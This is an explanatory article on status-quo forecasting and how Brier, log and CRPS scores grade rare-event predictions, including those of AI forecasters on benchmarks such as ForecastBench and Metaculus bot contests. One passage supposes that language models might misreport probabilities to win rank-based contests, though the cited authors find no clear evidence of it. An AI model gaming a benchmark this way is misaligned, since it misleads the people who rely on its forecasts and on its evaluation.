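# Status-quo forecasting and the scoring of AI predictions of rare events

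## What is a status-quo forecast, and how are probability forecasts graded?

A status-quo forecast gives change little or no probability, regardless of the evidence in the particular case. Most things change little over a few weeks or months, so a forecaster who always expects no change is usually right. This makes forecasters hard to grade, because a good score may reflect knowledge of the subject or only the rarity of the event. The problem now matters for AI research because researchers test language models by asking them for probabilities of future events, and some of the events people most want forecast, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, have no past cases to count.

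Meteorologists met the same difficulty in 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental program that forecast, usually twice a day and for each of 18 districts, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March to May:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
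| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752, or 98.2%.

Yet Finley's warnings carried a lot of information. A tornado followed 28% of them, compared with fewer than 1% of his all-clears, and he caught 28 of the 51 tornado occasions, while a constant "no" would have caught none. Gilbert traced the fallacy to the assumption that tornadoes and their absence are equally hard to predict. The logician C. S. Peirce soon proposed a measure that subtracts the share of quiet occasions on which Finley gave a warning (72 of 2,752) from the share of tornado occasions on which he gave one (28 of 51). Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, and a constant "no" scores 0.

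### No change and more of the same

Meteorologists call a no-change forecast a persistence forecast, which the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *persistence forecast* defines as a forecast that future weather will be the same as present weather. The entry also notes its use as a yardstick for other methods. A trend forecast instead extends the present rate of growth or decline into the future. Northern Vermont University's *The Trend Technique* shows the difference with an exercise in which it is warm and raining, and a cold front with snow behind it will arrive in three hours. For six hours from now, the persistence forecast is warm rain, while the trend forecast, which assumes the front keeps its present speed, is cold and snow.

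Course slides from the University of New Mexico give formulas for the no-change and trend forecasts. For a series that runs from y₁ to its latest value y_T, the no-change forecast for h steps ahead is y_T. The trend forecast is y_T + h(y_T − y₁)/(T − 1), the latest value plus h times the average past step. If a series has climbed from 100 to 200 in ten steps, the no-change forecast for five steps ahead is 200 and the trend forecast is 250.

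Confusing the two habits can lead a reader to mistake the direction of an error. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave the language model Opus 4.6 price data from the Brazilian hyperinflation of 1985–1989. The model's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its forecasts followed the trend and predicted too much change, with medians roughly seven million times too high.

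A low probability does not prove a status-quo habit either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics) that year, and he counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI. But a forecaster could reach 5% by weighing the evidence closely or by giving 5% to every large change, and we cannot tell which from the number alone. Where the habit does exist, it may be a sincere belief, a response learned from feedback, or a deliberate tactic for winning. Distinguishing between these requires evidence about how the forecaster arrived at the numbers.

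### Questions, resolutions and base rates

A binary question has a yes or no answer by a stated date. It resolves when the organisers check an agreed source and record the outcome as 1 for yes or 0 for no. For example, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a question on whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, which the organisers resolve using a database of political conflict.

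ForecastBench is a live benchmark that tests AI systems on questions nobody can answer yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. New questions are added continually, and forecasts are graded as the questions resolve. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record on past, mostly short-range, questions), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. On FutureEval, another live benchmark, professional forecasters scored higher than the best AI systems in summer 2026, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the margin far from significant. When contestants are this close, the choice of grading formula can easily decide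 which one ranks first.

The base rate of an event is the share of comparable questions or cases in which it happens. For Finley's tornadoes it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. The figure depends on which cases count as comparable. In Murphy's monthly breakdown, it is 1.5% for April and 2.5% for the eight-hour forecasts in May.

### Four ways to grade a forecast

Write p for the forecast probability of yes and y for the outcome.

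- Accuracy reads any p of 0.5 or more as "yes" and anything lower as "no", then reports the share of answers that were right.
- The Brier score is (p − y)². Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.
- The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln p if the answer is yes, ln(1 − p) if it is no. The best possible score is 0 and there is no worst. Many authors flip the sign so that lower is better.
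- The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a forecast of a number. Its formula is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where y is now the number that came up, F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was in fact no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Each threshold x gives a binary question, "will the number be x or less?" The CRPS is the Brier score on that question, added up over every threshold (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

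Suppose Niger had 10 protests this month (the numbers are invented). A forecaster gives an 80% chance of 10 again next month and a 20% chance of 20, so p = 0.2 on the binary question about a 10% rise. If there are then 20 protests, the forecast counts as wrong on accuracy because 0.2 is below 0.5. The Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the log score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. At each threshold between 10 and 20, the forecaster gave an 80% chance that the count would be no higher, but it was higher, so each threshold contributes 0.8² = 0.64 to the CRPS. Over the range of 10 protests, the CRPS is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4.

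The table adds two other outcomes, and a status-quo forecaster who is certain of 10.

| Forecast | Protests next month | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 10, 20% on 20 | 10 | right | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.4 |
| 80% on 10, 20% on 20 | 20 | wrong | 0.64 | −1.61 | 6.4 |
| 80% on 10, 20% on 20 | 40 | wrong | 0.64 | −1.61 | 26.4 |
| Certain of 10 | 10 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
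| Certain of 10 | 20 | wrong | 1 | −∞ | 10 |
| Certain of 10 | 40 | wrong | 1 | −∞ | 30 |

The two forecasters have the same accuracy in every row. Their Brier and log scores can differ, but those scores are the same whether protests double or quadruple, because both results count as a "yes". Only the CRPS takes into account how far the forecast missed.

Infinite penalties also occur with real forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared several agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinitely bad. That only happens when a forecaster rules out something that then occurs. People disagree about whether one such error should ruin a whole record. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, thought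 it unacceptable to treat a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". But for someone mainly concerned with a rare disaster, the difference between zero and one in a thousand may be exactly what the score should measure.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of all the events given a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Consider a forecaster who answers every question with the base rate b. Events happen at exactly the stated rate, so calibration is perfect. Discrimination is nil, since every case gets the same number. The Brier score is (1 − b)² in the share b of cases where the event happens and b² in the rest, so the expected score is

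b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

A forecaster who always gives the base rate b as the probability has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0196 for events with a base rate of 2%. When b is small, these are status-quo forecasts, and they score close to the perfect 0 even though the forecaster knows nothing about any particular case.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show how calibration alone can mislead. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the "10%" cardinals, or 20%, is elected. The informed forecaster still gets the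 better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), because the score reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likely candidates from unlikely ones.

Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination, which is how well the forecasts tell one day from another. Flares occurred in 30.3% of their test cases, so the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.211. For the best forecasts, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, miscalibration worsened that score by 0.006 and discrimination improved it by 0.073, giving 0.144.

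### What a proper score guarantees

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised his score to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by stating something they didn't believe to get a better score. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts, three of them for occasions when it rained. His version of the score adds up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double the modern range. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would score 0.42. By the same formula, one who gave rain a 0% chance every time would score 0.60. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

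The modern name for this property is propriety. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of

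p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe makes the expected score worse. The log score and the CRPS are strictly proper too.

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, meaning that an honest forecast has the best expected score but other forecasts can tie with it. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of more protests expects to be right 80% of the time whether they say 20%, 0% or 49%, because accuracy depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%. For any event that never looks more likely than not, a careful estimate and a flat "no" therefore get the same score.

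Finley would have beaten the constant "no" if he had forecast 28% in place of "tornado" and 0.85% in place of "no tornado", the frequencies with which tornadoes followed each forecast. His mean Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0182 for a constant 0% and 0.0179 for a constant forecast at the base rate. The frequencies come from hindsight, which flatters him somewhat. Changing the scoring formula alone would not have been enough, because his original forecasts, treated as 100% and 0%, get a Brier score of 0.034, which is still worse than the constant "no".

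The guarantee covers only a forecaster's own expected score. It does not settle how two flawed forecasters compare, because different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. The best forecaster comes out ahead in the long run, but on any given set of questions an honest forecaster can lose to a less honest one. In the Niger example, if the honest 20% is correct, the forecaster who is certain of no change gets the better Brier score four times in five. Honesty also does not maximise the chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted arranging the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was correct.

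## How can predicting no change beat an honest forecast under a rule that rewards honesty?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average across all possible outcomes, but a contest or benchmark grades forecasters on the outcomes that occurred. When events are rare, a status-quo forecaster does only slightly worse on average than an honest one and scores better most of the time.

### What it costs to say zero

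Take an event with a true chance p. An honest forecaster who knows this says p, and a status-quo forecaster says 0. On the Brier score, where lower is better, there are two cases:

- If the event does not happen, the honest forecaster scores p² and the status-quo forecaster scores a perfect 0. The honest forecaster falls behind by p².
- If the event happens, the honest forecaster scores (1 − p)² and the status-quo forecaster scores 1. The honest forecaster moves ahead by 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

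Forecasting 0 instead of the true chance p worsens the Brier score by p² per question on average. This is the score's penalty for misreporting, (q − p)², with q = 0. For p = 2%, it is 0.0004. The honest forecaster scores 0.0004 worse than one who says 0 on each question where nothing happens, and 0.0396 better when the event occurs, so one event makes up for 99 questions without one.

Over n questions with k events, the honest forecaster's total lead is

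k(2p − p²) − (n − k)p² = 2pk − np²,

which is positive only if k/n is greater than p/2. At p = 2%, events have to occur on more than 1% of the questions.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a formula for the gap between any two forecasters' Brier scores. For forecasts of p and 0, the gap in favor of p is 2p(y − p/2), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is also the profit from buying 2p lottery tickets at p/2 each, when a winning ticket pays 1 and a fair price would be p. The honest forecaster therefore buys at half price, but at p = 2% the tickets still lose 98% of the time, and whenever they lose, the forecast of 0 gets the better score.

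The same threshold applies to a forecaster who is honest but mistaken. On the Brier score, overestimating the probability of a rare event by more than a factor of two is worse in the long run than always forecasting zero. Someone who sincerely says 2% when the true rate is 0.8% will do worse than a flat zero however many questions there are.

### Fifty questions at 2%

With 50 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 2%, the honest forecaster scores better than one who predicts no change if at least one event occurs. The table shows how often that happens.

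| Events among 50 questions | Chance | Honest total | "Always No" total | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.02 | 0 | "always No", by 0.02 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.98 | 1 | honest, by 0.02 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.94 | 2 | honest, by 0.06 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.90 or more | 3 or more | honest, by at least 0.10 |

The chance that no event occurs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If none occurs, "always No" gets a perfect score, which nobody can beat however many people enter.

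Adding questions helps the honest forecaster only slowly. Over 99 questions, the honest forecaster still needs only one event to win, and the chance of seeing none is 14%. Over 101 questions, the honest forecaster needs two events, and "always No" wins 40% of the time.

To see how many questions would separate the two reliably, compare the expected lead with its random variation. The number of events has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), and each event is worth 2p, so the lead has an expected value of np² and a standard deviation of 2p√(np(1 − p)). The expected lead is twice the standard deviation when

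n = 16(1 − p)/p.

This is 144 questions for p = 10%, 784 for p = 2%, 1,584 for p = 1% and 15,984 for p = 0.1%. In each case, the questions would include about 14 to 16 events on average. Even after 784 questions at p = 2%, "always No" has a 1% chance of being ahead of the honest forecast.

Errors near 50% show up in fewer questions than errors near zero. MacKay finds that a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every coin toss has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. It takes about twice as many questions to expose a forecaster who rounds 2% down to zero.

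Real contests are smaller than this. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ranked 173 AI bots on 297 questions, with $50,000 in prizes. The winner's average score was 18.9 (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the runner-up's was 18.3 (13.5 to 23.0). If each of the 297 questions had independently had a 2% chance of resolving Yes, "always No" would have had a 6% chance of beating an honest forecaster.

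Standard tests of significance can make the problem worse. One common method, the bootstrap, estimates the role of luck by drawing new sets of questions at random from the ones already asked. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) develops a version for language-model leaderboards and applies it mainly to coding tasks. But if none of the 50 events happened, none of the redrawn sets will contain an event either. "Always No" then comes first in every set, and the ranking looks certain even though it could have reversed if some of the events had happened.

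### One shock behind many questions

So far the questions have been independent. Suppose instead that all 50 depend on the same shock, which has a 2% chance of happening. If it happens, every answer is yes, and otherwise every answer is no. "Always No" then ranks first 98% of the time. The table shows some cases in between.

| Separate 2% shocks behind the 50 questions | Chance that "always No" ranks first |
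|---|---|
| 50, one for each question | 36% |
| 10, each deciding 5 questions | 82% |
| 5, each deciding 10 questions | 90% |
| 1, deciding all 50 | 98% |

The honest forecaster's expected lead is 0.0004 per question in every row. But when a single shock decides all the questions, the honest forecaster has a 98% chance of losing by 0.0004 per question and a 2% chance of winning by 0.0396 per question. The sample-size formula still applies, but to the number of possible shocks rather than the number of questions, so fifty questions about one possible war or epidemic could amount to a single observation.

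Metaculus ran into this problem in its 2024 contest for AI bots. Its example is a set of questions about which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. The answers are linked because many countries will report cases if the disease spreads, while most will report none if it stays contained. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so that three questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. The weights changed the rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

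By that formula, our 50 questions would count as 5.6. This weighting stops one shock from dominating a larger contest and makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but it can't change who did better within the group. If nothing happened, "always No" still scores better on those questions under any set of weights.

### Does a harsher penalty help?

Under the log score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so a status-quo forecaster who knows the rule will forecast a small probability instead, such as 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, an honest forecaster at 2% scores ln(0.999/0.98) = 0.0192 lower than the status-quo forecaster. If it does happen, the honest forecaster scores ln(0.02/0.001) = 3.00 higher.

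| | Brier score, 2% against 0% | Log score, 2% against 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead per question for the honest forecaster | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| Quiet questions that one event makes up for | 99 | 156 |
| Event rate the honest forecaster needs | above 1% | above 0.64% |
| Questions until the expected lead is twice its standard error | 784 | 422 |
| "Always No" first, 50 independent questions | 36% | 36% |
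| "Always No" first, one shock behind all 50 | 98% | 98% |

The harsher penalty roughly halves the number of questions needed, and a floor of 0.01% would reduce it to 298. The harsher penalty also leaves more room for overestimates. A forecaster who says 2% still does better in the long run than one who says 0.1%, even if the true probability is only a third of the 2% forecast.

The last two rows don't change, because one event was already enough to put the honest forecaster ahead. When there are no events, the choice of rule doesn't affect the order, because every strictly proper rule gives a lower probability a better score if the answer turns out to be no. The log score increases the status-quo forecaster's loss only when an event happens.

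The log score may not deter someone who is playing to win, either. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction contests for football tournaments and switched from the Brier score to the log score after 2014. Near the end, some players put all their probability on one outcome, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

These calculations assume that organisers record the right answer. Paleka and colleagues work out what happens when they sometimes get it wrong, and the result goes against forecasts close to zero. They suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each recorded answer is wrong with probability η. With the log score's sign flipped so that lower is better, an honest forecaster expects a score of ½ + η. Another forecaster clamps, which means reporting t whenever the true probability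 is below t, and 1 − t whenever it is above 1 − t. This forecaster expects

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). At that point clamping improves the expected score by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive whenever there are any errors. If 2% of answers are wrong, the best clamp is 3.8%, and it improves the score by 0.0008. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolves questions.

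Clamping helps because the rule rewards reporting the probability of the recorded answer, which can differ from the probability of the event. If the event has probability p and each answer has a chance η of being recorded wrongly, the chance of a recorded yes is η + (1 − 2η)p. With a 1% error rate, the best report is 2.96% for a 2% event and 1.1% for a 0.1% event. In the second case, about nine in ten recorded yeses are mistakes, so the score depends mostly on how well the forecaster anticipates recording errors.

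Errors in recording outcomes hurt the status-quo forecaster when they run in both directions. In the 50-question example, a 1% error rate lowers the chance that "always No" gets a clean record from 36% to 22%. Errors in only one direction can help. If organisers miss half of all events and never record one that didn't happen, the best forecast to report for a 2% event is 1%, and the chance of a clean record rises to 61%.

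### Prizes for rank

In the examples so far, both forecasters choose their numbers without thinking about the ranking, and who comes first depends on luck. A prize for rank gives them a reason to choose numbers that raise their chance of coming first by luck.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If the event is "nothing changes" and both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if something changes, which they think has a 20% chance. If the 80% forecaster instead reports anything above 90% while the rival stays at 90%, they win whenever nothing changes, which they think has an 80% chance. The rival has the same reason to raise their own forecast.

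With many entrants, the incentive can reverse. Suppose everyone forecasts 0% for an event that has a 2% chance of happening, and the organisers break ties by lot. Each of the N entrants then has a 1/N chance of winning. An entrant who forecasts 10% instead wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 2% of the time. That is better than 1/N if there are more than 50 entrants. A prize for rank rewards extreme forecasts that few others are making, and those may be forecasts of change.

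The 2022 contest winner whom Paleka and colleagues quote bet on change. *Who predicted 2022* (Alexander, 2023) reports that the contest had 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions, graded on the log score. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, estimated his chance of winning as the probability of being right divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. He thought others were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also move inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have in isolation, "since last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

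Other high finishers in the same contest had different motives. One prizewinner credited putting more weight on "no change" than most people did, which seems to have been a sincere view of the year ahead. The entrant in eighth place wrote on the entry form that he was being deliberately overconfident because he cared only about the chance of doing very well. We know their motives from what they told the organiser and could not have inferred them from the scores alone.

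Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used a simulation to measure the incentive to distort forecasts. They put a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions into a contest with 30 less accurate players and five questions about numerical quantities. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two.

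They also simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions, in which some skilled forecasters took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer at random to 0% or 100%. These forecasters finished in the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly finished there least often, behind even unskilled forecasters, whose larger errors sometimes happened to be in the direction of the outcome. More questions weaken the effect. In the simulations with numerical questions, the incentive to distort a single answer was much smaller after about ten questions.

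#### Staking everything on one election

Correlated questions make this tactic more powerful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out a probability under each election result and averages the two. A forecaster who wants the best chance of a top score picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. If the election is a toss-up, this gives excellent scores half the time and terrible ones otherwise.

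Coin flips give a simple version of the idea. A hidden fair coin decides whether every visible coin has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and the honest one says 1/2, which is the correct probability for someone who can't see the hidden coin. The table shows each forecaster's expected log score per flip, where higher is better. The last column is the average of the other two.

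| Forecast | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, over a long run of flips, almost always comes second. Assuming that a rare shock will not happen is the same kind of bet, but it wins 98% of the time, while the election bet wins half the time.

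None of this shows that language models do it on purpose. Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether current systems use such strategies, since the models' answers are not very consistent with one another. But if someone tests many models with different biases, one may come out on top because its particular overconfidence happened to suit the period. Sempere and Lawsen similarly argue that an incentive can affect human forecasters through deliberate choice, but also because those who happen to behave in the rewarded way rise to the top, or because forecasters treat a flawed score as feedback and learn from it.

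*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that luck can decide who wins a forecasting contest even when nobody behaves strategically. Aldous simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions, where the entrants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate entrants never won. The most accurate entrants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate entrants were wrong in lucky directions and scored higher. The effect faded when even the best entrants made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that entrants' errors were independent, which is unrealistic when everyone reads the same news.

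#### Can organisers fix the incentive?

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which an entrant's chance of winning depends on how far their score exceeds the average of the others' scores, so that honest reporting maximises that chance. For rare events, however, the winner is almost random. For example, suppose two entrants forecast one event that has a 2% probability, and each entrant's chance of winning is one half plus half their lead in Brier score. Against an entrant who always predicts "No", an honest forecaster's chance of winning would be 50.02%, compared with 50% for also predicting "No". For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The probability that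 this picks the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

Sempere and Lawsen also suggest lotteries but note that the payout is hard to set. If it barely depends on the score, forecasters have little reason to work hard, but if it depends too steeply, the original problem returns. For correlated questions, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single election or pandemic affects all the results.

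Flawed incentives can also favour forecasts of change. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen showed that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper, because it gave too much weight to early forecasts on questions that resolved early. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. Under that rule, the opening forecast with the best expected score was 74%.

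### A 2%-a-year catastrophe

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to long-range forecasts. If the world has a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, one takes 50 years to arrive on average. At that point, Sempere argues, people who have been saying 2% will have a worse record than those who have been saying roughly 0%. He also suggests that short-range questions can teach forecasters habits, such as expecting slow change, that serve them badly over longer periods.

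On the Brier score, the argument holds until the catastrophe happens. The status-quo forecaster, who says zero, has a perfect record up to that point, and there is a 67% chance that this lasts at least 20 years. The catastrophe usually reverses the ranking. If it comes in year 50, the honest forecaster's total penalty is 49 × 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.98, slightly better than the status-quo forecaster's 1. The status-quo forecaster stays ahead after the catastrophe only if it took more than 100 years to come, which has a 13% chance. On the log score, with a forecast of 0.1% in place of zero, it would have to take more than 157 years, which has a 4% chance.

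Sempere's conclusion therefore holds for most of the time when anyone would consult the record, although not at the point he names. The timing matters because people use a record to decide whom to believe before a catastrophe, and if nobody survives the catastrophe, nobody will see the record corrected.

One reply is that forecasters answer many questions, so someone who often bets on 2% chances should fairly soon come out ahead of someone who often bets against them, provided the 2% figures are accurate. A forecaster who answers 500 independent 2% questions a year reaches the 784 required by the sample-size formula in about 19 months, and one who answers 50 a year needs almost 16 years. It takes 784 years with one question a year about a pandemic, or with 50 a year that all depend on whether there is a pandemic.

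The reply works where rare events are plentiful and separate, as with company bankruptcies in different industries or unexpected results in local elections. A forecaster who has beaten "always No" on 784 bankruptcies and elections has shown that their 2% forecasts are informative about those kinds of events. To use that record as evidence about their pandemic forecasts, we have to assume that their skill carries over.

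## Why does an average score give rare events so little weight?

Given enough questions about rare events, an honest forecaster eventually beats one who always says no. But most benchmarks mix rare events with questions that could easily go either way, and report a single average. Paleka and colleagues work through a set of 100 questions, of which 50 have a base rate of 50%, like coin tosses, and 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always gives the base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first half, 0.0475 on the second and 0.149 overall. Two specialists improve on this:

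- The first foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and scores 0.125.
- The second knows nothing about the rare events but improves the coin-toss half from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10.

A lower Brier score is better, so the second specialist wins easily. Getting from 0.25 to 0.15 takes real skill, equivalent to giving 82% confidence to one side of each coin-toss question and being right 82% of the time. Matching the first specialist would take much less skill. The table shows how much perfect foresight of rare events can improve the Brier score, and how good a forecaster would have to be on the same number of coin-toss questions to get the same improvement.

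| Base rate of the rare events | Gain from perfect foresight, per question | Confidence and success rate on coin tosses for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 72% |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 64% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 53% |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. By this arithmetic, that is true for base rates of about 1% or lower, but at 5%, perfect foresight improves the average score almost five times as much as telling 40% from 60% does.

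The gap between the two specialists nearly disappears under the log score. The first scores 0.347 and the second 0.338, with the sign flipped so that lower is better. Both rules are strictly proper, so both reward honest forecasts, but the gap changes because they give different weights to the decisions that people might base on a forecast.

### A score as a sum of decisions

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the example of an AI system's answer that may be faulty. Sending it to a human reviewer costs c, and releasing a faulty answer costs 1. If the chance of a fault is q, releasing the answer costs q on average, so review is worthwhile when q is greater than c. At q = 30%, the operator should send the answer for review if c is 0.20 but not if c is 0.40. The probability threshold for taking a precaution is therefore its cost as a share of the harm it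 prevents.

We can measure a mistake by how much more it costs than what someone with perfect foresight would have paid. A needless precaution costs an extra c. A missed event costs an extra 1 − c, because someone with perfect foresight would still have paid c for the precaution.

Now imagine many people who all act on the same forecast q, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act. Their losses add up to ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2.
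- If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has acted for nothing. Their losses add up to ∫ c dc from 0 to q, which is q²/2.

Doubling these gives (1 − q)² and q², the two cases of the Brier score. The Brier score is twice the average loss of people whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. (Some authors leave out the factor of two, which does not affect rankings.)

The log score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). With this weight, the first sum becomes ∫ (1/c) dc from q to 1, which is −ln q, and the second becomes ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q). These are the two cases of the log score with its sign flipped. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%.

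In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Mark Schervish extended a 1966 result to show that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such losses, so choosing a rule means choosing how much each threshold counts. Reid and Williamson, in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), loosely compare this weighted sum to writing a complicated signal as a sum of simple waves.

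Accuracy measures only whether forecasts fall on the correct side of 50%, which treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally harmful. It therefore gives forecasts of 20% and 0% the same score. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three conferences, and few papers used the Brier or log score.

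Thresholds also show what was wrong with judging the papal election by calibration, which favoured a flat 1% for all 100 cardinals over the better-informed forecast of 10% for each of five front-runners and 0.5% for the rest. Suppose a publisher is deciding which cardinals' biographies to commission in advance:

| Publisher's threshold | With 1% for everyone | With five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
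| Below 0.5% | commissions 100, wastes 99 | commissions 100, wastes 99 |
| 0.5% to 1% | commissions 100, wastes 99 | commissions 5, wastes 4 |
| 1% to 10% | commissions none, misses the pope | commissions 5, wastes 4 |
| Above 10% | commissions none, misses the pope | commissions none, misses the pope |

Every publisher with a threshold between 0.5% and 10% does better with the informed forecast, and no publisher does worse, even though the forecast looks miscalibrated.

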